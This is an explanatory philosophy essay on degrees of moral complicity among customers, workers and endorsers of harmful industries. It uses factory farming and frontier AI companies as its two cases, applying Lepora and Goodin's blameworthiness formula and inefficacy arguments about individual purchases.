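# Complicity in harmful industries: buying, working and endorsing, from factory farming to AI

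## The dispute and the distinctions it needs

Complicity is moral involvement in a wrong committed mainly by someone else. The driver of a getaway car is complicit in a robbery, and the robbers, who commit the main wrong, are the *principals*. Cases are harder when the principal is a company or a whole industry. Many people buy what a large industry sells, fewer work for it, and some praise it in public, but few of them decide what it does. Campaigners against factory farming have long argued about how to judge these people, and critics of artificial intelligence companies now have much the same argument.

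Suppose a schoolteacher thinks that AI may kill everyone. She pays each month for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, because it helps her plan lessons. Her oldest friend works at Anthropic. She has also recommended Claude to several hundred strangers on a teachers' forum. Some people who share her fear would call her a hypocrite for all three. Others would accept the subscription but object to the forum post.

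Who is right depends partly on unsettled facts about AI, but we can also ask what follows about the teacher's subscription, her friend's job and her post if the industry is gravely harmful. Someone who rejects that premise can still follow the reasoning. "Gravely harmful" has to cover risk as well as damage already done. What the teacher fears may never happen, but it is still serious to impose a large enough chance of death on people.

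### Factory farming

The comparison with farming comes from the critics themselves. Watts made it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers. Watts doubted that Anthropic was any safer per dollar than its rivals, and likened paying it to "buying from a factory farm with 20% more thumb twiddling".

Factory farming means raising animals in large numbers and close confinement. The term has no fixed definition, according to Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023). The nearest official category is the American "concentrated animal feeding operation", a farm that confines animals for at least 45 days a year and holds more than a threshold number of them. A medium-sized one has 300 to 999 cows, or 37,500 to 124,999 chickens. The criteria don't include floor space, so they measure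 crowding only roughly.

Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) uses United Nations data to count 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered for food in 2024, about 1.85 per cent more than in 2023. Most were chickens. The total excludes fish, which the UN records by weight. *Farmed animal welfare*, from the campaign group Humane World for Animals, gives a higher figure of 94.4 billion land animals a year, but that includes hens kept for eggs.

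The number of these animals that come from factory farms can only be estimated. The Sentience Institute, a research group, estimates that factory farms hold 74 per cent of the farmed land animals alive at any one time and virtually all farmed fish, but warns that the land figure relies on a source with an unclear method. World Animal Protection's *The Factory Farming Index* estimates that 76 billion animals were in intensive systems in 2020, which would be about 86 per cent even of the larger 2024 slaughter total. Some of the gap probably comes from comparing a single-day count with a yearly total. Most chickens on factory farms live less than two months, so one shed can hold several flocks in a year, and these chickens make up far more of the yearly total. For the United States, Our World in Data reports a share of 99 per cent.

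Critics object to the killing, but most of their complaints concern how the animals live. According to Humane World for Animals, producers keep billions of them in cages or crates so small that they can barely move. The data site Voronoi reports that farmers commonly take calves from their mothers shortly after birth, and castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic. Chickens grow so fast that after six weeks many struggle to stand for long. The animals need heavy doses of antibiotics to survive these conditions, and World Animal Protection counts the resulting antibiotic resistance among the industry's harms to people. Here too, someone who thinks that a chicken's suffering counts for very little will not accept that the industry is gravely harmful, however many chickens suffer.

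### The charge against AI companies, and its denial

A *frontier AI company*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general AI models. The most serious charge against these companies is that they create an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Unusually, some of their own staff agree. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), backed a colleague who had just resigned in protest. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable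 than people.

Hubinger was writing about future systems. He called the risk from existing models "low", as GDN Online reported, and worried about AI that might soon improve itself. On his view, the systems that might kill the teacher are future ones, not the chatbot she pays for. If her subscription does any harm of this kind, it does so by helping to fund the chatbot's successors.

The 10 per cent is one person's judgement, and Axios concedes that outsiders cannot validate such warnings, but the figure is not unusual. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees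 of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that others in the debate give odds of 20 per cent or far higher. A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone alive amounts to roughly 800 million expected deaths. If Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the figure is still 80 million, so accepting the "if" does not require much pessimism.

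The charge does not depend on a risk of extinction either. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does not worry much about extinction but still called for a public boycott. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he objects that the companies are knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without public consent, and that they already cause harm. In *Can AI Be Made Ethical?* (2026), the software developer Tim Bray accuses the industry of building its models on work stolen from artists and scientists, using energy on a scale that sets back the fight against climate change, and planning to replace hundreds of millions of knowledge workers. He adds that training the models depends on badly paid people, mostly in poorer countries, who do soul-destroying work correcting them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) flagged the companies'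 turn to military contracts as an emerging harm, and the index gave failing safety grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

These critics do not always like each other's arguments. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has dwelt on future catastrophe and neglected the harm that current chatbots can do. People with opposite hopes for AI can also make the same accusation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety, which published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), signed the statement that November. Other signers include Nate Soares, whose institute fears extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster.

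Which charge is true matters to a user. If the companies took writers' work without paying, they have already done the wrong in making the product, somewhat as a hen has already been kept in a cage to produce an egg. If the problem is the risk of extinction, the wrong lies mostly in what the companies do next.

Many people reject the charges. Axios reports that some critics think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that suits them. If these critics are right, the extinction charge fails, but the companies still look bad. A more favourable view is that AI will do far more good than harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten, and the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023)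 that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. If Amodei and Andreessen are right, the teacher did the forum a favour and the boycotters need to justify their boycott.

Some people inside the companies accept the danger and defend the work anyway. In remarks that Nolan quotes, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Someone who finds the second reason convincing may think that the industry is gravely harmful but that one company in it makes matters better. The teacher could then accept the "if" about AI as a whole and still deny that Anthropic is the principal in any wrong.

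### Four judgements about a person

Much of the heat in these disputes comes from running four judgements together.

An act is *wrong* if one ought not to do it. Bray grants that AI can write good code faster than he can, but he declines to use it because he does not see how he could do so and feel ethically comfortable. This is a judgment about using the tool, and someone could make it without thinking less of the people who use it.

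How *blameworthy* someone is for an act depends on what they knew, what they intended and what they could have done instead. Imagine that the teacher's father uses the same chatbot to write to his landlord, and has never heard that anyone fears it. If using it is wrong, they both do wrong, but he deserves little blame or none. People can also be blamed for acts that weren't wrong. If AI turns out to be harmless, the teacher will have done nothing wrong by subscribing, but one might still blame her for going ahead for the sake of her lesson plans when she believed she was helping to fund a catastrophe.

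*Bad character* is a matter of how someone is disposed to act across many situations. Antonin (2026), a software engineer, infers character from acts in the title of a blog post, *Good people refuse to do bad things*, and tells engineers who keep their heads down and collect their pay not to think of themselves as contributors to humankind. The inference is weak, because one job is thin evidence about a whole life and decent people often do wrong things, particularly when everyone around them does the same. Sometimes people judge a person's character from an opinion alone. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, argues that AI threatens terrible harm and that boycotts will not stop it, and writes that strangers who hear this presume the speaker is "a booster, a shill, a fascist, a fool".

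The last judgement is that a person is *tainted by association*, meaning that someone who has not done the wrong is morally compromised by closeness to those who have. A campaigner for PauseAI, a group that wants AI development halted, came near to this in a farewell post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*. The campaigner refused to be friends with anyone who works for an AI company and told the forum's readers, "You should all be ashamed of your complicity". One reader who had given PauseAI $30,000 replied that writing off such people was a bad idea. Another commenter defended the post, saying it was aimed at people who think the companies may well kill everyone but stay on friendly terms with them and their staff.

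That defence works only if the taint is treated as an act that has effects. Perhaps friendliness makes jobs at AI companies respectable, or keeps people from speaking out (in the same discussion, social conformity is blamed for the lack of open opposition). If so, one can ask how much it contributes. If not, the friendship shows only that two people know each other. The teacher's friendship with an Anthropic employee is therefore no evidence against her until someone identifies an effect it has.

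In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026), two critics of the AI industry, describe the opposite confusion: people hear criticism of AI systems as an accusation that users are "bad people". They write that their own complaint is about the systems, the companies behind them and the governments in thrall to those companies.

### Buying, working and endorsing

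*Buying* is obtaining a product on terms that give its producer something it wants, usually money. Using a chatbot for free is a weaker form of buying, since the company may gain a future subscriber and usage figures to show investors. A person who eats meat that a supermarket has thrown away uses the product without buying it. If the teacher's school paid for her account, the school would be the buyer, and she would be a user whose demand gave the school a reason to pay.

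*Working* is supplying labour that the producer uses in its business, normally for pay. The worker need not be employed by the producer, so the definition covers contractors who correct a model's answers as well as researchers on Anthropic's staff. It also covers the person who repairs the office lifts, though hardly anyone would judge that job the same way as designing the next model.

*Endorsing* is public speech or conduct that presents a product or company as worth supporting. Paying for a product is not endorsing it. The essay *AI's chicken sandwich problem* gives the example of a fast-food chain whose politics its author detests. Buying a meal there does not mean agreeing with the owners, although it does give them money to spend on their causes. Someone who remarks that Claude is good at fractions is reporting on a product, but someone who tells several hundred teachers "You should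 try it" is endorsing it. An influencer whom the company pays to say so is both endorsing the product and working for the company.

Shareholding fits none of the three neatly. Anthropic is now a public company, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, so the teacher could own shares in it. If she buys them in the company's own offering, her money goes to the company, as it does when she pays for a subscription. If she buys them from another investor, the money goes to that investor, and the company gains at most a slightly firmer share price. It seems best to treat shareholding as similar to buying, except that a shareholder has a financial reason to hope the company grows, whereas a customer can wish it ill and lose nothing if it fails. Employees who hold stock have that reason on top of their wages.

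## How complicity comes in degrees

The oldest account of degrees of complicity still in use began as an account of who, besides the thief, must compensate the victim of a theft. In the *Summa Theologiae*, a thirteenth-century theology textbook, Thomas Aquinas argued that anyone who causes a theft owes restitution, and he repeated a list of nine ways to cause one: command, counsel, consent, flattery, receiving, participation, silence, not preventing and not denouncing. Flattery here means praising a man for his courage in stealing, and receiving means giving thieves shelter or other help.

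Five of these people always owe restitution: the one who orders the theft, the one whose consent it required, the one who shelters or assists the thieves, the one who joins in and shares the booty, and the official who fails to prevent a theft that it was his duty to prevent. Counsellors and flatterers owe it only if the theft probably resulted from what they said, because advice and praise do not always influence anyone. If a thief had already decided to steal, someone who praised his courage owes nothing. Someone who merely fails to denounce a thief also owes nothing, unless his office obliges him to speak.

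Aquinas was deciding who owes restitution, which is a separate question from who did wrong. A man who orders a theft that never takes place owes nothing, since nobody has lost anything, but he still did wrong by ordering it. Flattery that changed nothing may likewise deserve blame. Aquinas did rank the people who owe restitution. The commander must pay first, then the person who carried out the theft, then the rest.

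### The servant and the ladder

Later Catholic theologians also discussed helpers who disliked what they were helping with. Their stock example was a servant who holds the ladder while his master climbs through a window to rape a woman. Some writers had excused the servant if he feared serious harm, which they took to include dismissal or even his master's angry looks. Pope Innocent XI condemned that excuse in 1679.

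In the next century Alphonsus Liguori drew the distinction that Catholic writers still use. *Formal cooperation* is helping a wrongdoer while sharing the wrongful aim, and it is always wrong. *Material cooperation* is helping without sharing the aim, and it can be permissible if the helper's own act is not wrong in itself and the helper has a good enough reason. The reason must be stronger the worse the wrong is and the closer the help comes to it. Holding the ladder is *proximate* cooperation, while making it in a workshop across town is *remote*. A carpenter who suspects what the ladder is for might cite the need to feed his family. The servant who holds it needs a much better reason, perhaps a threat to his life, though some theologians would not accept even that.

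Most people who work for an industry they think harmful are material cooperators, since they want the wages and not the harm. But a salesman on commission earns more when the company sells more, so he has adopted at least part of its aim, even if he would rather earn the money some other way. He is hard to classify if the only options are sharing the aim and not sharing it.

### Lepora and Goodin's four factors

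In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, who was a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin replaced these lines with scales that measure degrees of complicity. The book opens with a young soldier asking Lepora, after a medical talk in a war-torn country, whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and then wondered whether she had become complicit in the rapes he would commit.

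Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity. Under their definition, a complicit person voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrong and knows, or could and should have known, both that the act contributes and that what it contributes to is wrong. The person doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's aim. Anyone who meets this threshold has "a case to answer", but may have a good answer.

Some people are involved in a wrong without being complicit in this sense. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), a summary of the book, excludes co-principals, whose acts are part of the wrong itself. It also excludes people whose involvement has no causal effect, such as someone who pardons a crime after it is over. For everyone else involved, blameworthiness depends on four factors.

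**Badness** is how bad the main wrong is, not how wicked the wrongdoer is. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a stranger, and Jim shoots. Jim's act is worse, but Sam deserves more of the blame because Jim acted under duress.

**Responsibility** depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing to the main act, and knew that the main act was wrong. A helper who didn't know but should have is treated as if they knew, but only if they could have found out.

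**Contribution** has the most parts. The main one is *centrality*, which Lepora and Goodin define as the share of the possible ways the wrong could come about, weighted by probability, in which the helper's act is necessary. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the master gets in by the ladder, a 20 per cent chance that he gets in by an unlocked door, and a 20 per cent chance that he gives up, the ladder's centrality is 60/80, or 0.75. A contribution also counts for more if few chance events and choices lie between it and the wrong, if nobody can reverse it, or if the helper drew up the plan. A scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb and one who does a technical job on it purely for pay are both complicit, but the planner contributes in a way that the technician does not. A helper who keeps adjusting to what the others do, so that the plan succeeds, contributes more than one who only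 follows instructions.

**Shared purpose** is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's aims, how strongly the helper holds those aims, and how much they guide what the helper does. Formal cooperation scores high, and the salesman on commission scores in the middle.

The book first presents blameworthiness simply as a "function of" the four factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an essay on the book, gives the way they combine:

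blameworthiness = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility multiplies every other term, so if it is zero, the total is zero. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal to the robbery but deserves no blame. If only shared purpose is zero, the first product still counts, so the servant who hates his master's errand is still to blame for helping with the ladder, unless he acted under duress.

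The formula gives the wrong result when contribution or badness is zero. If contribution is zero, it still returns responsibility times shared purpose, so a man who sits at home approving of a burglary gets a positive score. He may be blameworthy for his nasty attitude, but he isn't complicit by Lepora and Goodin's own definition, because he contributes nothing. If badness is zero, there is no wrong to be complicit in, but the formula still includes responsibility times shared purpose. The obvious fix is to settle first whether anyone has done wrong, and then apply the formula only to people who have crossed the threshold.

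The total is also only a *pro tanto* judgement, meaning that it counts one consideration and leaves out others. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed and treated refugees in camps where the forces responsible for the genocide were using those refugees as human shields. Lepora and Goodin argue that the agencies knew, or should have known, that the militias were diverting aid and using it to grow stronger. That made the agencies complicit, but giving medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic was still right because of the lives at stake. The formula leaves those lives out. Someone who works for a harmful company to make it safer would likewise have to weigh that benefit separately.

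Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the same idea to a fertility doctor whose clinic pushes expensive extras of doubtful value. Because the doctor offers the extras and knows how the clinic sells them, the doctor is blameworthy to that extent (*pro tanto*). Whether the doctor is blameworthy overall depends partly on whether they then challenge the clinic's policy, do less to support it, or at least state openly why staying is justified.

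### Unnecessary help

All this assumes that complicity involves at least a potential contribution. Many people object that their own contribution to a large wrong makes no difference, and philosophers disagree about whether that excuses them.

The blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, set out in *Complicity* (2000) to question two common assumptions: that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled whether it happened. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and any one of them could truthfully say that the city would have burned without him. In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz nevertheless holds each of them accountable for the firestorm because each had a *participatory intention*, which is an intention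 to do one's part in something a group does together.

John Gardner, a legal philosopher at Oxford, thought that complicity always involves making a difference. He argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that principals make a difference directly and accomplices make theirs through principals. Someone who hires a hitman causes a death by causing another person to kill. The hitman is still the killer, and being paid makes him no less responsible.

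A good way to test these views is to imagine a burglar whose friend lends him a crowbar, although he already owns one and would have got into the house anyway. He might use the borrowed crowbar, carry it as a spare but never use it, or never receive it because it was lost in the post.

Gardner would call the friend complicit if the burglar uses the crowbar, because the friend's help made a contribution. If the parcel never arrives, the friend has only tried to be an accomplice, which may be wrong but is not complicity. Gardner saw that even a crowbar the burglar uses is a problem for his view, because it does not increase the number of burglaries. Part of his reply is that helpers can seldom be sure their help is superfluous, and the risk of tipping the balance supports a general rule against helping. He also thought there was a deeper reason, which he explained through an arms dealer who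 says that someone else would make the sale if he did not. The dealer's sales are still his own, and he has to justify them. He could cite the sales he kept from other dealers in his defence only if he went into the business to prevent those sales.

Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, conceded that a crowbar lent to a burglar was necessary for the particular burglary committed with it. But he did not think every accomplice could be shown to be a cause in this way. The law can also convict someone who supplies a second set of tools in case the first set breaks. His main concern was the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda after 2001 defending abusive interrogations. Much of the abuse would probably have happened without the memoranda, and some of it may have happened before they were written. Kutz held that the lawyers could still be complicit, because an accomplice's act need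 only be the kind of thing that might have made a difference.

Lepora and Goodin reach nearly the same conclusion as Kutz about the spare crowbar, but for a different reason. They judge a contribution by what the helper could expect beforehand. A back-up assassin who never needs to fire is "potentially essential", because the first assassin's gun might have jammed. The spare crowbar therefore counts for something, though less than a burglar's only crowbar would. By the same reasoning, the lost parcel should count too, since the friend expected it to arrive. This seems right for blame, because the sender deserves no credit for the post office losing the parcel.

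Kutz's account has more difficulty with someone who helps knowingly but doesn't join in. A shopkeeper who sells the crowbar knowing it is for a burglary, but not caring whether the burglary succeeds, intends to take part only in a sale. Lepora and Goodin object that people can contribute to a wrong without joining in it, just as someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, tries to close this gap by widening Kutz's principle to include people who participate knowingly. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, instead proposes that one person can be accountable for another's wrong by having authorised the other to act on their behalf, even if the harm would have happened without any one person's contribution.

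Customers of a large industry are more like the shopkeeper. Hardly anyone who buys a chicken means to take part in raising chickens, so a theory that relies on the intention to take part will tend to excuse buyers regardless of what their money does. Employees, by contrast, knowingly do their part in an organised effort, and Kutz's theory fits them well, including those whose absence nobody would notice.

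### Scoring a chicken company

Devolder (2021), in *Genome Editing in Livestock, Complicity, and the Technological Fix Objection*, applies factors much like Lepora and Goodin's to factory farming. She considers scientists who edit the genes of pigs to make them resistant to a common and costly virus. Their work helps to keep factory farms going by saving them a lot of money. But the farms would carry on without it, and the work is far back in the causal chain, so she thinks the contribution is modest. She also takes intentions into account. The philosopher Adam Shriver, a vegan who wants factory farming to end, has argued for editing farm animals to suffer less from pain. Devolder considers him less complicit than scientists whom a factory farm pays to get more meat from each animal.

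She does not use numbers, but adding some is a good way to see which judgements most affect the result. Suppose a company raises a million chickens a year in crowded sheds, and that this is a grave wrong. Each factor is scored from 0 to 1. The scores below are illustrative, and someone else could reasonably choose others.

The owner designed the business and scores 1 on everything. The formula does not strictly apply to him because he is the principal, but his total shows the top of the scale. The shed worker fills the sheds and removes the dead birds. He knows how the chickens live, but there is little other work nearby, which halves his responsibility. He is close to the harm, but the company could manage without him, and he wants little from the business except his wages. The advertising writer has visited the sheds, could easily find other clients, and invents the happy hen on the packet.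 Like the owner, she wants the company to sell more chicken. The customer eats twenty of the company's chickens a year. He once saw a documentary about such farms and prefers not to think about it. His contribution is his share of the company's output, 20 chickens in a million.

| | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
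| Advertising writer | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Shed worker | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Customer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.00001 |

The writer's total is 0.72, of which 0.18 (0.9 × 1 × 0.2) comes from what her advertisements do and 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6) from what she wants. Her score for shared purpose therefore accounts for three-quarters of her blame, which makes it the most important number in the table, and it is also one of the most doubtful. The owner presumably crowds his chickens to save money, not because he wants them to suffer. The writer shares the relevant purpose if it is selling chicken, but she may not share it at all if it is keeping chickens in crowded sheds, and in that case perhaps even the owner deserves less than 1.

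Two changes, neither far-fetched, would put the shed worker above her. If we cut her shared purpose to 0.1, her total falls to 0.27. If we also learn that he could have worked at the sawmill for the same pay, and raise his responsibility to 0.9, his total becomes 0.36.

The worker might not belong on this scale. If the wrong consists of putting chickens into crowded sheds and leaving them there, he is one of the people who do it, and Lepora and Goodin would have to call him a co-principal. Gardner thought that some acts, including killing, cannot be done through another person. On his theory, the worker who breaks a chicken's neck is its killer, and the owner who told him to do it is an accomplice in that killing, although still the principal in running the business. Aquinas, by contrast, ranked the man who gives the order first. We therefore have to say what the wrong is before scoring anyone,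 and people who agree that the company is dreadful may describe the wrong differently.

The estimate of the customer's contribution assumes that each purchase has an effect in proportion to its size. Some philosophers think that a single purchase almost certainly has no effect, in which case his contribution would be even smaller, or zero. The choice of unit doesn't matter as long as it is consistent. We could score the customer as contributing a tiny amount to the suffering of a million chickens or as contributing fully to the suffering of twenty, and contribution multiplied by badness would be the same. But it would be a mistake to count the badness of the whole company and then give him a large contribution because he paid the full price of his own dinner. People who say that every meat-eater has "blood on their hands" sometimes make this mistake.

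A more serious fault is that the formula does not multiply shared purpose by badness. For someone who thinks a chicken's suffering matters only a tenth as much as the table assumes, the worker's total falls from 0.20 to 0.065, which seems reasonable, but the writer's falls only from 0.72 to about 0.56. Wholeheartedly sharing an apple thief's aim likewise adds as much blame as wholeheartedly sharing a murderer's. The formula doesn't specify a fix, so the scorer has to choose one. Multiplying the second product by badness as well would bring the writer down to 0.072. The scorer could instead build the badness of the purpose into the score for sharing it.

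The same feature produces an odd result among customers. Suppose a second man buys the same twenty chickens, but likes the company so much that we give him 0.5 for shared purpose. His total is 0.25, more than the shed worker's 0.20. Approving of cruelty may be worse than carrying it out reluctantly for a wage, but it would be strange to conclude this from how we chose to add two numbers that have no common unit.

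### Objections to the number

Hugo Slim, in his otherwise admiring review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, notes Lepora and Goodin's "penchant for formulas" and finds the resulting framework "a bit clunky", though useful. Multiplication also requires more precision than anyone has. If the worker's responsibility is 0.5, he is exactly half as responsible as someone who acts freely with full knowledge, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that 0.5 was right and 0.4 was wrong.

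Lepora and Goodin warn that the parts of a contribution may interact. The virus researchers are both far from the harm and unlikely to be essential to it, but these may be largely the same fact, so a scorer who lowers their complicity score for each could be counting it twice.

Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, distinguish the *scope* of a person's blame, or how many things they are to blame for, from its *degree*. In their view, members of a group who share intentions, influence one another and know what the others are doing become blameworthy for more of what the others contribute. A single total, such as the shed worker's 0.20, combines scope and degree, so it could mean slight blame for everything the company does or heavy blame for what happens in one shed. These call for different responses, and in the second case he might reasonably start by improving that shed.

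Slim also expects some readers to find the approach too permissive and to want a more absolute line about certain businesses, and he mentions gambling, pornography and abortion clinics. A score can't express an absolute line. Someone who thinks that nobody may ever work in a slaughterhouse won't be persuaded by a score of 0.04 for a particular job there, but the low score doesn't show that they are wrong.

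The scores are safest when used to find out why two people disagree. If one campaigner scores the advertising writer higher than the shed worker and another does the opposite, they can compare entries and may discover that they differ only about how easily the worker could leave. Stanbury and colleagues get most of this benefit without arithmetic by turning the factors into questions about the doctor: how much the doctor knew, how freely the doctor acted, how much the clinic relied on the doctor, and whether the doctor shared the clinic's aims.

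## Buying and using the product

A customer who buys twenty of a company's million chickens may contribute nothing to any harm the company does to them. A supermarket doesn't change its order because one customer chose lentils, so the wholesaler orders as many chickens as before and the farmer raises as many. Philosophers call this the *inefficacy objection*. It would equally excuse a teacher who pays $20 a month for a chatbot.

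If millions of people stopped buying chicken, farmers would raise fewer chickens. *Excerpt from ‘Doing Good Better’* points out that what millions of people do is only the sum of what each of them does, so it would be odd if one person's purchases made no difference.

### One purchase in N

Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have all given much the same reply, which starts from the fact that shops order in batches. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, give the example of a shop that orders fifty more chickens after every fiftieth sale. Of every 50 customers, 49 change nothing and one triggers an order for fifty birds. A customer can't tell which she is. Her *expected effect* is the probability that she triggers an order multiplied by the size of the order, which is 1/50 × 50, or one chicken.

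The size of the batch doesn't change the expected effect of buying a chicken. If one purchase in N triggers an order for N birds, the expected effect is (1/N) × N = 1 bird. Kagan thought a shopper could rely on this without knowing N, because a butcher who wants to avoid both empty shelves and rotting meat will order about as many chickens as he has sold since the last order.

Norcross applied the reasoning to a whole diet. He imagined that 250 million Americans eat 25 chickens a year each, and that the industry cuts production only when 10,000 of them give up chicken. Someone who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 chickens a year, so the expected number spared is 25 a year. He admitted that the 10,000 was a guess. Singer added that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their likely effects on everyone's welfare, should value a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens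 the same as a certainty of saving ten.

### Slack in the supply chain

*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) showed that buying a product doesn't always raise expected production by about one unit. In its example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and a neighbour burns the rest. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer could therefore cause 5,000 extra shirts, but only by being the 18,001st buyer. Sales have never come close to that number, so the chance is far below 1 in 5,000 and the expected effect of buying a shirt is almost zero.

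Budolfson thinks meat is similar. Supermarkets and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date and ends up as pet food or animal feed, and he argues that this slack absorbs the effect of any one purchase before it could reach a farm. A rancher who owns his land also tends to raise as many cattle as he can afford to breed and feed, and a tiny change in the price of beef will not alter that.

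Budolfson also points out that if waste in the supply chain makes buying harmless, factory farmers could make their meat less objectionable to buy by raising more animals and throwing more of them away. He takes this as a reason to doubt that effects can fully explain why buying is wrong.

*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) raises a different problem. Slack that absorbs one person's abstention may also absorb a hundred people's. If so, the hundred have no more reason to abstain together than each has alone. Anyone who thinks a million abstainers would help has to explain how many abstentions the slack can absorb.

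### How far production falls

McMullen, an economist, and Halteman, a philosopher, accept that Richard's customers make almost no difference. But they argue that shoppers are in a different position because they don't know where the thresholds are. Budolfson compares a meat-eater to someone voting in a one-sided election, but that voter knows from the polls that the result won't be close. A shopper who knows that her supermarket wastes meat still doesn't know whether its next order depends on her. Even if the supermarket throws away thirty chickens a week however many it sells, its orders will still rise and fall with its sales.

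They also explain how production can respond to small changes in price even though most farmers ignore them. When demand drops, the typical farmer absorbs the loss, but some farmer is always close to giving up, and that one fails to get a contract, waits longer for the next delivery of chicks or sells the land. The full response takes perhaps six months to a year.

*Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) cites an estimate by the economists Norwood and Lusk that production rises by about 0.76 of a chicken for each extra chicken people buy. The figure is less than one because extra demand raises the price, which leads other people to buy less. On this estimate, someone who stops buying twenty chickens a year reduces annual production by about fifteen.

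The estimate describes large shifts in demand, so Isaacs and colleagues need further argument to apply it to one purchase. They argue that if a million extra purchases lead farmers to raise 760,000 extra chickens, the average effect is 0.76 chickens per purchase, and one purchase can have much less effect than that only if others have more. They add that a million extra chickens in a week, spread across the United States, comes to fewer than three per supermarket. It would be strange if the effect of buying one chicken in one city depended heavily on whether people in other cities had bought a few more.

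Their other argument allows production to rise in jumps of whatever size Budolfson assumes. Nobody knows how close total sales are to the next jump, so a buyer has to average the effect of a purchase over all the possible totals. Suppose we expect Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens this year and are 95 per cent sure that this is right to within 20 million. The chance that the true total falls in any particular band one million wide is then at most about 4 per cent. Isaacs and colleagues prove that, if a million extra purchases never add more than two million birds, the expected effect of one purchase is at least 0.76 − (2 × 0.04), or 0.68 of a chicken. The argument doesn't apply to Richard's customers, because their uncertainty about his sales is very small compared with the distance to his threshold.

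Not everyone accepts these results. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* calls the attempts to show that individual vegans have an effect "unsuccessful or at best inconclusive". No one has traced the effect of a single purchase up the supply chain, and 0.76 is an estimate that depends on how buyers and farmers respond to prices. Critics also doubt that farming is as competitive as McMullen and Halteman suppose.

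For chicken, though, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to excuse the buyer. Isaacs and colleagues point out that a true figure of 0.25 would affect the argument only as much as if chickens spent ten days on a factory farm instead of forty. Budolfson's argument is stronger for beef from cattle that graze on leased government land, where the number of permits limits the herd and ranchers tend to use every permit.

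### Buying that changes nothing

Some philosophers think that buying factory-farmed meat would be wrong even if it had no effect. Adrienne Martin, as McMullen and Halteman summarise her view, thinks it is wrong because the buyer belongs to a group. Consumers of factory-farmed meat together signal a demand for it, and each is complicit in what the group does, whatever her own purchase contributes. Kutz's theory has trouble with customers because they may not intend to take part in raising chickens. Martin's view avoids this problem because they do take part in buying them. Julia Driver also argues that consumers can be complicit in cruelty that their purchases do not increase.

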